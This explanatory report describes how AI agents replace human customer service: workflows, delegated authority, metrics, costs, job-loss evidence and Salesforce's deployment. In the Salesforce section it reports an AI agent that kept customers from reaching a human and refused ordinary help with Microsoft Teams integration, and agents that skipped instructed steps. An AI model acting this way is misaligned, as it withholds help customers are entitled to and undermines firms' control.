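# Replacing Human Customer Service with AI Agents: Tasks, Authority, Safety and Accountability

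## How customer service works and what an AI agent does in it

Customer service is the help a firm gives people before, during and after a purchase, including answering questions, changing orders and accounts, fixing faults and settling complaints. Large firms usually run it through a contact centre, which takes enquiries through several channels: telephone, email, live chat, text message and social media. An automatic call distributor holds phone callers in a queue and sends each one to a suitable person based on the caller's number, the number they dialled or their choice from a recorded menu. Emails and chats become numbered cases, or tickets, which collect everything anyone writes about the problem.

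The human agents who answer customers may be employees of the firm, freelancers, or workers at an outsourcing company, often abroad. The Philippines built one of its fastest-growing industries on this work, helped by lower labour costs and a steady supply of graduates who speak American-style English. An outsourced human agent follows the client firm's instructions and uses its software, with whatever access the client grants.

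### Tiers, policies and permissions

Support organisations divide the work into tiers. A tier is a level of the organisation, and higher tiers take harder cases and usually have wider powers. The most common arrangement, according to TechTarget's *Customer service tiers and escalation paths explained*, has five:

- Tier 0 is self-service: help pages, forums and chatbots, with no human agent. Customers use it to reset passwords or check on an order.
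- Tier 1 is the first human contact. Generalists work from scripts and documented fixes. Routine requests make up 60% to 80% of tickets at consumer-facing firms.
- Tier 2 specialists have broader access to the firm's systems and take on complex billing disputes and technical faults.
- Tier 3 consists of senior product experts and engineers.
- Tier 4 is outside the firm, for example a payment processor whose component caused the fault.

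Escalation means passing a case to a person or tier with more knowledge or authority. Firms set triggers for it, such as a time limit or a level of complexity. Tiered support tends to go wrong at this step because customers have to explain everything again when a case is passed on without its history.

A human agent works under a written policy and a set of software permissions. The policy sets out what customers may have, such as a refund on goods returned within 30 days. The permissions determine what the agent's login can do, such as view an order, change an address or refund up to a certain sum. Together they define the agent's delegated authority, which is the power a firm gives whoever handles a case to take actions such as paying a refund or waiving a fee. Discretion is the part of that authority that lets its holder depart from the usual rule in an unusual case, for example by accepting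 a return on day 33 because the customer was in hospital.

Firms often give first-tier agents little of either. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) argues that this can be profitable. Dukes and Zhu's article for general readers, *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), describes interviews with call-centre managers, as well as an Indian call centre that served a seller of language-learning products. The centre's first-tier human agents could send a replacement or report on an order, but the centre did not let them give refunds. A caller who insisted on one had to ring the American headquarters during business hours.

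That extra call adds to the customer's hassle cost, which is the time and effort needed to pursue a claim, expressed in money. Someone who values their time at $20 an hour and expects to spend two hours on the phone will not pursue a $30 refund. Redress is whatever a wronged customer obtains, whether a refund, a correction, compensation or a reversed decision.

### What managers measure

Managers have long tracked handling time, the length of a contact. Microsoft's *Measuring What Matters* (2026) puts the average at 6 to 8 minutes in financial services, 8 to 12 in healthcare and 12 to 18 in technical support. A short call saves nothing if the customer calls back the next day, so managers also track repeat contact. The usual measure is first-contact resolution, which a Microsoft list of metrics defines as the share of cases solved at the first interaction with no return within seven days.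 The industry average is around 70% to 75%. Customer satisfaction, which firms measure with a short survey after the contact, averages about 78%. Microsoft sells contact-centre software, and these figures are rough industry benchmarks that give only a sense of scale.

Automation brought two further rates to the fore. The resolution rate is the share of contacts in which the customer's problem was solved. The containment rate is the share that end without reaching a human agent, whether or not anyone solved the problem. Assembled, a maker of support software, calculates them as follows:

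Resolution rate = resolved cases ÷ total cases

Containment rate = (resolved cases + abandoned cases) ÷ total cases

Suppose an AI agent takes 100 cases, resolves 60 and hands 30 to staff, while the customers in the other 10 give up. Its resolution rate is 60%, but its containment rate, the share of cases not handed to staff, is 70%. Containment can therefore rise because more customers give up.

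However, firms define a resolved case differently. Intercom, which sells an AI agent named Fin, counts a case as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or if the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more, which it calls an assumed resolution. It charges the client firm $0.99 for either kind, but reverses the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. If the ten customers in Assembled's example had left after receiving an answer, the resolution rate for the same 100 cases would be 70% under Intercom's rule. Firms' published rates are therefore hard to compare without knowing their definitions.

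### Four kinds of automation

The oldest kind of automated customer service still in wide use is the telephone menu, which is used mainly to sort calls. The caller presses a key or speaks a word, and the system plays a recording, reads out a balance or puts the call in a queue.

Scripted chatbots brought the same logic to text. *AB 1609* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, distinguishes bots that lead the user through a flowchart of buttons from bots that search a typed message for keywords and return a stored answer. Both fail when the script doesn't cover a request, and the number of cases to cover grows quickly. Fin's documentation gives the example of a task that involves five systems, each with three possible states, which has 3⁵ = 243 possible paths. Designers write the main path and a few exceptions, and every other case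 goes to a person.

Another kind of tool advises the human agent but never acts for the firm. It summarises the ticket, suggests a reply and finds the relevant help page, mostly for Tiers 1 and 2, as TechTarget describes. The human agent can edit or ignore the suggestion and is still the one who issues refunds.

An AI agent is a system that talks to customers and can act in the firm's systems. It is built on a language model, which is software that has learned from a great deal of text to interpret and produce language. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* counts a system as an agent only if the model directs the course of the task, which includes choosing the next step, recognising when the work is complete and stopping if it fails. A chatbot that only composes answers is therefore not an agent. OpenAI lists three components of an agent, which are the model, written instructions,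 and tools, or small programs the model can call. Data tools read information, such as an order record, while action tools make changes, such as to the balance on a customer's card. When a firm connects an action tool that pays refunds, it gives software some of the authority it used to delegate to a person.

### A refund request, step by step

Suppose a customer paid $80 for a pair of boots that should have arrived eight days ago. The tracking page has not changed for a week. The customer opens the chat window on the shop's website and asks for a refund.

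The AI agent first has to establish who is writing. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of AI agents on simulated customers, includes a complete retail policy of the kind such an agent receives. The policy requires the agent to find the customer's account by email address, or by name and postcode, even if the customer has already supplied an account number, and to refuse any request that concerns another customer. A human agent used to decide whether a caller who struggled with the details was forgetful or a fraud. Fin's version of the identity check transfers the case to a person, with a security warning attached, after a set number of failed attempts.

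The system next classifies the message by intent, meaning the type of request, to determine which policy instructions apply. This used to be the human agent's first real decision. The classification matters because the message about the boots could concern a late parcel, a lost parcel or a cancelled order, and a shop may have a different rule for each. At Gorgias, which sells an AI agent to online shops, the shop chooses the intents that the AI agent may handle, and the rest go to staff. If a shop has written no instructions for an intent, the AI agent answers from general material such as the help pages.

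The AI agent then calls a data tool with the order number and gets back the items, the price, the promised date and the carrier's latest scan. A human agent had to move between three or four systems to find these while the customer waited, and also had to weigh the evidence. That is easy for the boots, since nobody claims they arrived, but harder when the carrier has marked a parcel as delivered and the customer denies receiving it. A person used to decide such cases, but Microsoft expects an AI agent to judge whether the parcel probably went astray and whether to offer a replacement or a refund.

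Whether the customer gets the $80 back depends on how the firm has set up the decision. In Fin's example for damaged goods, ordinary code checks the date against the refund window, and the AI agent pays automatically if the sum is below a threshold such as $100. With the same settings for late parcels, the boots would qualify. Intercom's *Practical examples of Fin Procedures* treats an overdue order more cautiously. The AI agent tells the customer the status, writes a note with the carrier and the expected date, and escalates the case. Under the retail policy in τ-bench, the AI agent would have to transfer the customer to a human agent, because it can cancel an order that has not been processed and return one that has arrived, but has no tool for an order that has been processed but not yet delivered. A human agent or supervisor used to decide, with the customer on the line, whether eight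 days was late enough for a refund. Now whoever writes the instructions and sets the threshold makes most of that judgement in advance.

Goodwill compensation can work the same way. The airline policy that Yao and colleagues wrote for their test allows the AI agent to give a $50 certificate per passenger after a delay, but only to customers with silver or gold status, travel insurance or a business-class ticket. The customer must also complain, change or cancel the booking, and ask for compensation; the agent may not raise the subject first. An economy passenger with neither status nor insurance gets nothing, however serious the delay. The agent has delegated authority to issue the certificate but almost no discretion over when to do so.

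If the answer is yes, the AI agent in τ-bench must list the details of the change and get an explicit yes from the customer before it calls the action tool. The tools themselves enforce some limits. The retail tools return an error if the agent names a payment method that is not on the customer's profile, even if the customer has persuaded the agent to use it. Other limits appear only in the agent's instructions. The airline's cancellation tool does not check whether the fare allows cancellation, so only the model's reading of the policy can prevent a forbidden refund. Firms can move more of the rules into software. Commslayer, a small vendor, lets a shop set percentage, amount and daily limits on refunds.

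The airline policy requires the AI agent to deny requests that break the rules, and permits a transfer to a human only for requests beyond the scope of its tools. A customer with a good reason for an exception may therefore be refused without reaching anyone who could grant one. A human agent without the authority to make the exception could at least decide that the case was worth taking to a supervisor.

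Some cases go to a person. OpenAI recommends a handover when the agent repeatedly fails to understand the customer, and before risky steps such as large refunds, at least until the firm has more confidence in the system. The person can take over the whole conversation or approve a single step. Perrott explains how approval works in *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures*. Fin pauses and sends a human agent a card with the question and the relevant data. The human agent fills in a field, such as approved or not approved, and Fin continues. The human agent can also take over. If nobody responds within a time limit, Fin leaves the conversation and passes it to the team. In Intercom's example, only refunds above $500 need approval, and Perrott also suggests requiring it for exceptions and goodwill gestures. The firm's settings determine which cases a person decides.

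Finally, the system stores the conversation and any approval, and labels the case as resolved, handed off or abandoned. Managers watch rates based on these labels. Human agents used to write the closing note and choose the label themselves, and could be tempted to make their results look better. At Assembled, another AI system now scores every conversation that an AI agent handles.

People disagree about how much of this sequence humans should continue to handle. Some vendors and executives want AI agents to handle nearly every contact, with a small staff for the rest. Others would leave human agents in charge of the conversation and use AI to make them faster and better informed. Unions and some legislators want the law to guarantee that customers can reach a person if they ask for one, however much the firm automates. The three positions differ on who should have the authority to make exceptions,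 how reliably AI agents follow policy, how customers are affected, and who is accountable for mistakes.

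## Which tasks firms automate and how many jobs have gone

Most customer-service departments now use AI, but few rely on it for all their work. Outsource Accelerator's *AI not replacing customer service jobs* cites a Gartner survey from autumn 2025, in which 74% of organisations had at least one use of AI in customer service and 20% had cut human agents because of it. A single use can be just a tool that summarises tickets. How much more a firm automates depends largely on the task.

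### What makes a task attractive

Four features make a service task attractive to automate. Customers ask for it often, so the cost of connecting an AI agent to the firm's systems spreads over many contacts. The firm can write down the rules. Someone can check the result, as when a new password works. And a mistake costs little to put right. A rough formula puts these together:

Yearly gain = contacts × (saving per contact − error rate × cost of an error) − cost of the system

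Suppose a shop gets 50,000 questions a year about order status. An AI agent saves $5 on each and gets 1% wrong, and each mistake costs the shop $20. The gain is 50,000 × ($5 − $0.20) = $240,000, less the cost of the system. Now suppose a lender gets 500 requests a year from customers who can't pay their bills. These conversations are longer, so the AI agent saves $15 on each. But it gets 5% wrong, and each mistake costs the lender $1,000 in compensation and bad debt. The lender loses $35 per case, plus the cost of the system.

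The formula counts only what a mistake costs the firm. If an AI agent wrongly refuses a refund and the customer gives up, the firm loses nothing straight away and may save money. The formula can therefore underestimate the total cost of automating a task when customers bear the cost of mistakes.

There are few reliable public figures on how much firms automate each type of task. The ranking below, roughly from most to least automated, is therefore a judgement based on what the AI agents on sale can do, the limits vendors recommend and the cases that written policies reserve for people.

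| Task | What AI agents typically do in 2026 | What typically stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| Order status and account questions | Answer nearly all of them | Missing or contradictory records |
| Password resets | Complete nearly all of them | Customers who fail the identity check |
| Returns and cancellations | Complete those within the policy and below a refund limit | Large refunds and exceptions |
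| Technical troubleshooting | Work through documented fixes and book repairs | New faults and faults that need an inspection |
| Retention offers | Make offers from a fixed list | Valuable accounts and negotiated terms |
| Billing disputes | Explain the bill and correct small, obvious errors | Disputed facts and large sums |
| Claims | Collect documents, fill in forms and check cover | Large or contested claims |
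| Complaints | Record, sort and draft replies | Investigation and compensation |
| Fraud | Flag suspicious payments and block cards | Deciding who bears the loss |
| Hardship cases | Collect details and explain standard options | Tailored payment plans |

Firms automate password resets even though mistakenly letting an impostor into an account can be very expensive. They do so because the language model doesn't have to verify the user's identity. Ordinary software sends a link or a number to a phone or email address that the firm already has on file.

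Returns and billing disputes often involve similar sums, but a return usually depends on the date of purchase, which is in the order record, while a billing dispute may depend on what a salesperson promised over the phone. Troubleshooting is easier than it sounds because the customer can check each fix immediately, so an AI agent can suggest the most likely ones in order. The results of retention offers, which are discounts for customers who want to cancel, are also easy to check because the customer either stays or leaves. However, that result measures the firm's success, and a customer who had already decided to leave may see the conversation as an obstacle.

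Claims are lower down because each one contains several tasks. Reading the documents and filling in the form is routine, but deciding whether the damage happened as the customer describes is not. Neeti Sharma, who runs the Indian staffing firm TeamLease Digital, says AI can cut the time spent on a claim by half or more. She also says, in the Chinese news report on Asian outsourcing *AI冲击亚洲外包产业* (黄, 2026), that two or three people with AI can do data entry that used to take ten. These are an executive's estimates, but they suggest that a firm can cut much of the labour in a task while a person still makes the decision.

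Complaints, fraud and hardship cases are less common, the rules for them are less clear, and a customer can lose a home or their savings if the firm makes a mistake. For example, when a criminal tricks a bank customer into authorising a payment, someone has to decide whether the bank should reimburse the customer. Lenders do use AI to chase overdue debts, a related task that involves many calls and a short script.

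Firms' announcements are a weak test of this ranking because they usually give the number of jobs but not the tasks. *Companies That Have Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* (O'Sullivan, 2024; last updated July 2026) reports that Uber is cutting 10% of its customer-service jobs, partly to "embrace artificial intelligence". Sky, the British broadcaster, cut 2,000 contact-centre roles in 2025 in what CXM's *Most Service Leaders Are Expanding Agent Responsibilities, Not Cutting Jobs, Gartner Finds* calls an AI-led restructuring. CX Dive reported that Salesforce reduced its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000. None of these totals can be read as a count of jobs that AI took over, because a restructuring can also include office closures and cuts that a firm wanted anyway.

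### Drive-throughs, reception and helpdesks

Taking a fast-food order has all four features that make a task attractive to automate. The volume is huge, the menu is fixed, the customer can check the order on a screen, and a wrong burger is cheap to replace. But early results were mixed. In July 2024 McDonald's ended a trial with IBM of automated order-taking in more than 100 American restaurants, though it still expected to use voice ordering in future. Taco Bell had voice AI in more than 500 drive-throughs by August 2025, when its chief digital officer, Dane Mathews, told The Wall Street Journal that the chain was rethinking where to use it. Customers had complained about errors, and one had ordered 18,000 cups of water as a joke. Mathews thought a person might do better at a busy restaurant with a long queue.

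The drive-through systems had to understand speech over engine noise, from customers who changed their minds mid-sentence, while other cars waited behind. Clear rules are little help if the software mishears the order. Speech models have improved since, so the trials are poor evidence of what current systems can do. Ordering by telephone is easier to automate because there is less background noise and the system can read the order back without holding up a queue.

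Some of the automation also relied on hidden labour. Presto Automation, which sold drive-through systems to restaurant chains, disclosed in 2023 that workers in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders, so part of the work on those orders had moved abroad.

Automating order-taking may not remove a job, since the worker in the headset often takes payments and packs bags as well. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of American payrolls, sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models. Cashiers and fast-food counter workers are in the second-lowest group. The highest group includes customer service representatives, receptionists, computer support specialists, telemarketers, bank tellers and insurance claims clerks, who all spend much of the day exchanging information.

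A receptionist's calls are mostly bookings, directions and transfers, which an AI agent can complete if it has access to the calendar. A person is still needed to greet visitors and notice when someone in the waiting room looks ill. Hotel desk clerks, who also hand over keys and deal with broken showers, are in the next lower exposure group.

Internal helpdesks are among the easier services to automate because the users are employees who have already logged in, the questions repeat, and a dissatisfied user can complain to a colleague. IT helpdesks reset passwords and grant access to software, while HR helpdesks answer questions about leave and pay. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told The Wall Street Journal in May 2025 that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred HR staff. IBM had meanwhile hired more programmers and salespeople.

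Outbound sales also fits the pattern for firms, because most sales calls fail anyway and a failed call costs the firm almost nothing. The calls burden the people who receive them more than the firm. In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that calls with AI-generated voices need the same prior consent as other robocalls, which limits this otherwise very cheap use.

### What managers told Gartner

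Nobody has a direct count of the customer-service jobs that AI has eliminated. The closest evidence is two surveys by Gartner, a research firm that sells advice to the managers it questions. Gartner asked 321 customer-service leaders about staffing in autumn 2025 and 275 in July and August 2026.

Gartner published the results of the earlier survey in two parts. *Only 20% of Customer Service Leaders Report AI-Driven Headcount Reduction* (2025) also found that 55% of leaders had kept staffing stable while serving more customers, and that 42% of organisations were hiring specialists such as designers of automated conversations. Gartner's *85% of Service and Support Leaders are Expanding Human Agent Responsibilities* (2026), published in April, reported that 31% of leaders had made layoffs because of AI or planned to make them by the end of March 2027. Both figures come from the same 321 leaders,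 but the 31% includes planned layoffs, so the difference between 20% and 31% is not a rise in job cuts over the winter.

*AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21% of leaders in the 2026 survey had cut human agents because of AI. The share of firms making cuts had barely changed in about nine months, though with samples of this size, chance alone could move each percentage by about five points either way. Firms that made cuts reduced their workforce by an average of 16.7% over the previous 18 months.

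If all the surveyed firms were the same size, and the 79% that made no cuts had held steady, the cuts would come to 0.21 × 16.7%, or about 3.5% of the firms' human agents. The real share could be well above or below that, because a bank with 20,000 human agents and a retailer with 50 count equally in the 21%, and the average cut is based on only about 58 organisations.

Some firms have already backtracked on job cuts. In the 2026 survey, 7% of leaders had rehired people after earlier cuts, and 11% planned to within the next 18 months. Gartner analyst Kathy Ross blames firms for cutting jobs based on what they expected AI to do, before it was proven to work. In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 jobs because of a new voice bot, then reversed the decision within weeks after its staff union challenged it, and apologised.

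Gartner's *Half of Companies That Cut Customer Service Staff Due to AI* (2026) predicted that half of such companies would rehire by 2027. If every firm that rehired is among the 21% that reported cuts, about a third of the firms that made cuts have already rehired. That is broadly in line with the prediction, but a firm that cuts 500 people and rehires 20 counts as having rehired. The published percentages don't show how many people returned or whether they returned to the same jobs.

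Disappointing returns may be one reason for the caution. *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% of the organisations in the 2026 survey had achieved the return they expected from AI. The other 96% did not necessarily lose money, because a firm can miss an ambitious target and still make savings.

The surveys also depend on managers' explanations. A manager may attribute cuts to AI that falling sales would have forced anyway, because this appeals to investors, or may avoid mentioning AI to spare the firm bad publicity. Surveys can also miss jobs lost at outsourcing contractors, since a firm that sends fewer calls to a contractor in Manila may truthfully report that it has cut none of its own staff.

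### Hiring freezes and attrition

Firms can often shrink their customer service workforce without layoffs because so many people leave. Suppose a contact centre employs 1,000 human agents and 30% of them resign each year. If it stops hiring, it has 700 after one year and 490 after two. Tallies of announced layoffs would not include these lost jobs, and no list would identify the people who lose out because they would have found work there and now have to look elsewhere.

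Firms freeze hiring more often than they dismiss staff. In Gartner's 2026 survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze and 20% reported forced staff reductions. The survey also found that 71% were moving people into different roles within customer service and 39% were moving human agents to other parts of the business.

The results of Gartner's autumn 2025 survey are harder to reconcile. In it, 63% of leaders said they were gradually reducing frontline headcount by not replacing everyone who left, yet only 20% had reduced staffing because of AI and 55% described staffing as stable. Most likely, the 63% includes plans, as the 31% for layoffs does, or some managers don't think of an unfilled vacancy as a cut. In either case, the 20% probably understates how many firms intend to employ fewer people.

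### Young workers in American payroll data

Payroll records show who is employed whether or not anyone has announced a layoff, so they don't rely on managers' explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

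They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers who had been in exposed jobs, there were now 89, and there would have been 110 if those jobs had kept pace with the others. That is a shortfall of 19% (1 − 89/110). By the same measure, it was 15% in July 2025.

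The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers into jobs exposed to AI, which is consistent with a hiring freeze. Young workers already in those jobs did not leave or lose them at a higher rate than before.

Customer service follows the same pattern. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly update for October 2026, employment of customer service representatives had fallen noticeably since November 2022 among those aged 22 to 25 and 26 to 30, and had grown in every older group. One explanation is that AI has taken over the routine first-tier questions that new recruits used to learn on, and firms keep experienced people for the rest. Two further findings support a role for AI. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to the language model Claude rather than work through them with it, and they were steepest in the states where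 people use Claude most.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that none of this establishes that AI caused the decline. The exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and were already declining before ChatGPT appeared, although they have since fallen well below their earlier level. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap between the most and least exposed jobs, from about 18 percentage points to 9. It's unclear how to interpret that result, because AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that people acquire at college.

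The ADP sample contains too many large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in that sample and about 2 points in the Census Bureau's nationally representative American Community Survey. The 2-point gap is too small to distinguish from zero. ADP also withholds the firms' names, so nobody can check whether those that stopped hiring had installed AI.

Offshoring makes job losses to AI particularly hard to measure in customer service. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that people cannot do remotely, which suggests that offshoring does not explain the overall pattern. But a contact centre can operate from almost anywhere. When one does not hire a young American, the work may have gone to software or to someone in Manila, and American payroll data do not show which.

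### India and the Philippines

If AI were replacing human agents on a large scale, the Philippines should be among the first places to lose jobs. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, and was still growing in late 2026. An industry association put full-time employment in contact centres and related office services at 1.68 million in June 2026, also an increase, according to *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). The association represents the outsourcing companies, so it has an interest in presenting the industry as healthy to clients and investors.

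Worldwide, however, call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. Headcount fell year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after not doing so in any of the previous 62. Revelio, a workforce data company, builds its counts largely from online professional profiles, so it has to estimate the number of call-centre workers without one, of whom there are many. The figure also doesn't show what caused the fall.

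Both trends can occur at once, because firms may be closing call centres in expensive countries and moving the remaining work to cheaper ones, where human agents with AI tools can handle more of it. According to Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is fuelling the offshore industry's expansion. Growth in the Philippines doesn't rule out AI replacing workers, since without AI the industry might have grown faster, or the same jobs might have stayed in Ohio.

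Evidence from India is larger in scale but less relevant to customer service. Nearly 6 million people work in Indian outsourcing, but the most dramatic figures are for software. India's top IT companies added a net total of 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2025–26 financial year, compared with thousands a year earlier, and Tata Consultancy Services laid off 12,000 people in 2025, as 黄 reports. Programmers and human customer service agents do different work, so a collapse in hiring programmers does not measure the risk to customer service jobs.

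Call-centre workers have still noticed a change. One Filipino worker said that the AI never passes on the cases it resolves, which leaves human agents with nothing to do. Outsourced agents may be affected early because many contractors bill by the hour or by the contact, so their revenue soon falls when fewer cases are transferred.

These jobs face a threat from possible US restrictions as well as from AI. The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026) reports that the United States is considering curbs on offshore call centres, and that the Philippines and India are preparing to fight them. If American firms then bring home fewer calls than they withdraw from Manila and Bangalore, AI agents will probably take some of the difference. Employment figures alone won't show how much of the loss was due to the law and how much to the software. For now, the more immediate concern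 in the Philippines is that the growing industry needs more openings for beginners, which resembles the concern in the American payroll data.

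## The case for letting AI handle nearly every contact

Some of the people who build AI agents expect most customer-service jobs to disappear and think customers will be better off. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made this case in July 2025 at a Federal Reserve conference on bank regulation. According to TechSpot's *Sam Altman warns AI could wipe out entire job categories*, he singled out customer support as work that would be "totally, totally gone". Altman said that a customer who calls a company now reaches something like a very capable person who can do whatever a human agent there could do and makes no mistakes, with no phone menu or transfers. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that it didn't bother him at all that this was an AI. Two months later, according to Roche's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Now Claims AI Will Take Customer Service Jobs* (2025), he predicted that many people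 who do support by phone or computer would lose their jobs and that the work would be "better done by an AI".

Marc Benioff, who runs the business-software company Salesforce, holds a similar view and has acted on it in his support department. In June, Salesforce (2026) agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, formerly Intercom, which renamed itself after its AI agent. Fin's chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, called the deal "a major win for consumers of the world". Zendesk (2026), another maker of support software, announced an "Autonomous Service Workforce" of AI agents for every channel. All these companies sell AI agents or the models behind them, so they gain if other firms adopt this view.

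### What customers and firms would gain

The most obvious benefit is that nobody waits. A human agent can talk to one caller at a time, while an AI agent can take thousands of contacts at once and work through the night. *Salesforce's AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams* (Fisher, 2026) reports that Florida Prepaid, a college savings plan, uses Salesforce's voice system for 75% of its calls in business hours and all of them after hours. Vivino, a wine app, serves 74 million users with 37 human agents.

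AI's staffing advantage grows with each language a firm supports. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one human agent on duty around the clock takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. Doing this for each of seven languages would take about 29 people, even if most of them had little to do at night. Salesforce's AI agent covers seven languages from one set of English help articles. When Salesforce added Japanese, the agent translated each question into English, found the relevant material and translated the answer back. Salesforce reports that the agent resolved 77% of more than 50,000 conversations in Japanese.

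Supporters also promise that AI will give every customer the same answer to the same question. Two human agents may read a refund policy differently, or one may give in to a caller who shouts. A language model can vary too, because it produces likely answers rather than guaranteed ones, as Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025) acknowledges. The company's solution is to have the model interpret the request and ordinary code carry out the important steps, so that "policies are followed exactly". The consistency then comes mostly from the code and covers only the steps written into it.

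High staff turnover makes training expensive. If a centre replaces 300 people a year and each needs eight weeks of training, it pays for 2,400 weeks of training a year before the recruits take on a normal load. Linda Saunders, a Salesforce manager quoted by Tredger (2026) in *Salesforce deploys new AI agents amid rising AI adoption*, says this makes an AI agent that can do the job from day one particularly useful to South African contact centres. Benioff adds that falling birth rates will make recruits harder to find, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*. This is a better argument for leaving vacancies unfilled than for dismissing people who want to stay.

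### Salesforce's own support department

Salesforce has made the best-documented attempt to put this view into practice, though nearly all the documentation comes from Salesforce itself. In October 2024 it put an AI agent on its help website, using Agentforce, the platform it sells to other firms. At first the agent received only about a tenth of the traffic, all from logged-in customers writing in English. Bernard Slowey, who led the project, told VentureBeat that the agent had 126 conversations in its first week, few enough for his team to read every one. By the following summer it was handling 45,000 a week.

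Salesforce found problems by reading the conversations that it had not seen in the rates. The AI agent initially passed only 1% of conversations to a person, and the team celebrated. The transcripts then showed frustrated customers who wanted a human while the AI agent kept trying to help. Salesforce made it easier to reach a person, and the share rose to about 5%. The team had also forbidden the AI agent to discuss competitors, including Microsoft, so the agent refused to help customers who wanted to connect Microsoft Teams to their Salesforce software.

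In late August 2025 Salesforce CEO Benioff said on a podcast that he had reduced his support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". Mitchell (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*, reports Benioff's claim that AI agents and human agents had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with nearly identical satisfaction scores. Shein (2025), in *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs*, reports that support costs had fallen by 17% since the start of the year.

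It's hard to see how the AI agent alone could have made 4,000 people unnecessary. That summer, executives told VentureBeat that after a million conversations it was resolving 84% of queries, but support cases had fallen by only 5%. Salesforce says its support team gets around two million requests a year, so a 5% drop would be about 75,000 over nine months, compared with some 840,000 conversations that the AI agent had resolved. Growth in the business may have hidden part of the effect. Even so, most of those conversations probably replaced a search through the help pages, which get 60 million visits a year, rather than a conversation with a person. Benioff, however, said that the same interactions were still happening and AI agents now handled half of them (VCPost, *Salesforce Workforce Shrinks as Marc Benioff Credits AI for Handling Support Calls*, 2025).

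The company has also changed its description of what happened to the staff. In September 2025 it said that it no longer needed to fill support vacancies and had moved hundreds of people, 500 according to VentureBeat, into sales, professional services and similar work. Salesforce has since profiled some of them, including a support engineer who moved to contract renewals and could resolve the technical complaints that made customers want to leave. In February 2026 a spokesperson denied that Salesforce had laid off 4,000 employees or replaced 4,000 roles with AI, and attributed the change to redeployment, unfilled vacancies and people leaving (Bacudo, 2026, *Salesforce disputes reports it cut 4,000 roles over AI*). If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, more than 3,000 positions were lost by means other than redeployment, and Salesforce hasn't published how many people resigned and how many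 it dismissed.

The denial followed reports that the product was unreliable. At the end of 2025, The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on language models. Sanjna Parulekar, a Salesforce marketing executive, said everyone had trusted the models more a year earlier. She attributed the drop in trust to the models' randomness and failure to follow instructions, according to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. Bacudo describes a home-security company that told its AI agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation. The agent sometimes didn't, so Salesforce and the company made the survey an automatic step in ordinary software.

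Salesforce says it designed this deliberately and that its confidence in language models has grown. In *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Madhav Thattai, an executive in its AI division, explained the reasoning to Morgan. He said the models follow instructions less consistently as a process gets longer, and that in finance or healthcare "90% consistency is not okay". Benioff had earlier said the firm's AI agents were about 93% accurate. These statements describe the models of 2025, and newer ones are better at long tasks. But the statements show that Altman was wrong to claim that year that such systems did not make mistakes.

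Salesforce continues to use AI agents for customer service. In May 2026 it said they had handled four million enquiries in 15 months, twice as many as its human agents, Fisher reports. ServiceNow, a competitor, reportedly kept its support headcount steady while AI kept 75% of queries from reaching human agents, so heavy automation does not necessarily reduce staff.

### What a contact costs

The financial case depends on a few quantities. Suppose every contact goes first to an AI agent, and whatever it can't resolve goes to a person:

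Cost per contact with AI first = a + (1 − r)h + pL

Here a is the cost of the AI agent per contact, r is the share of contacts it resolves, and h is the cost of a human agent on each remaining case. The chance of a harmful error is p, and L is what such an error costs the firm. With the illustrative values a = $1, r = 0.65, h = $7, p = 0.02 and L = $40, this gives:

$1 + 0.35 × $7 + 0.02 × $40 = $1 + $2.45 + $0.80 = $4.25

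If an all-human service costs $6 per contact, the firm saves $1.75, or 29%. Each case left to humans costs $7 instead of $6 because the AI agent has taken the easy ones. The comparison is fair only if the $6 also includes the cost of human agents' mistakes.

The next table varies the resolution rate and the cost of an error and holds everything else constant. The saving disappears wherever the figure reaches $6.

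| Share resolved (r) | Error costs $40 | Error costs $100 | Error costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $6.00 | $7.20 | $9.20 |
| 50% | $5.30 | $6.50 | $8.50 |
| 65% | $4.25 | $5.45 | $7.45 |
| 80% | $3.20 | $4.40 | $6.40 |
| 90% | $2.50 | $3.70 | $5.70 |

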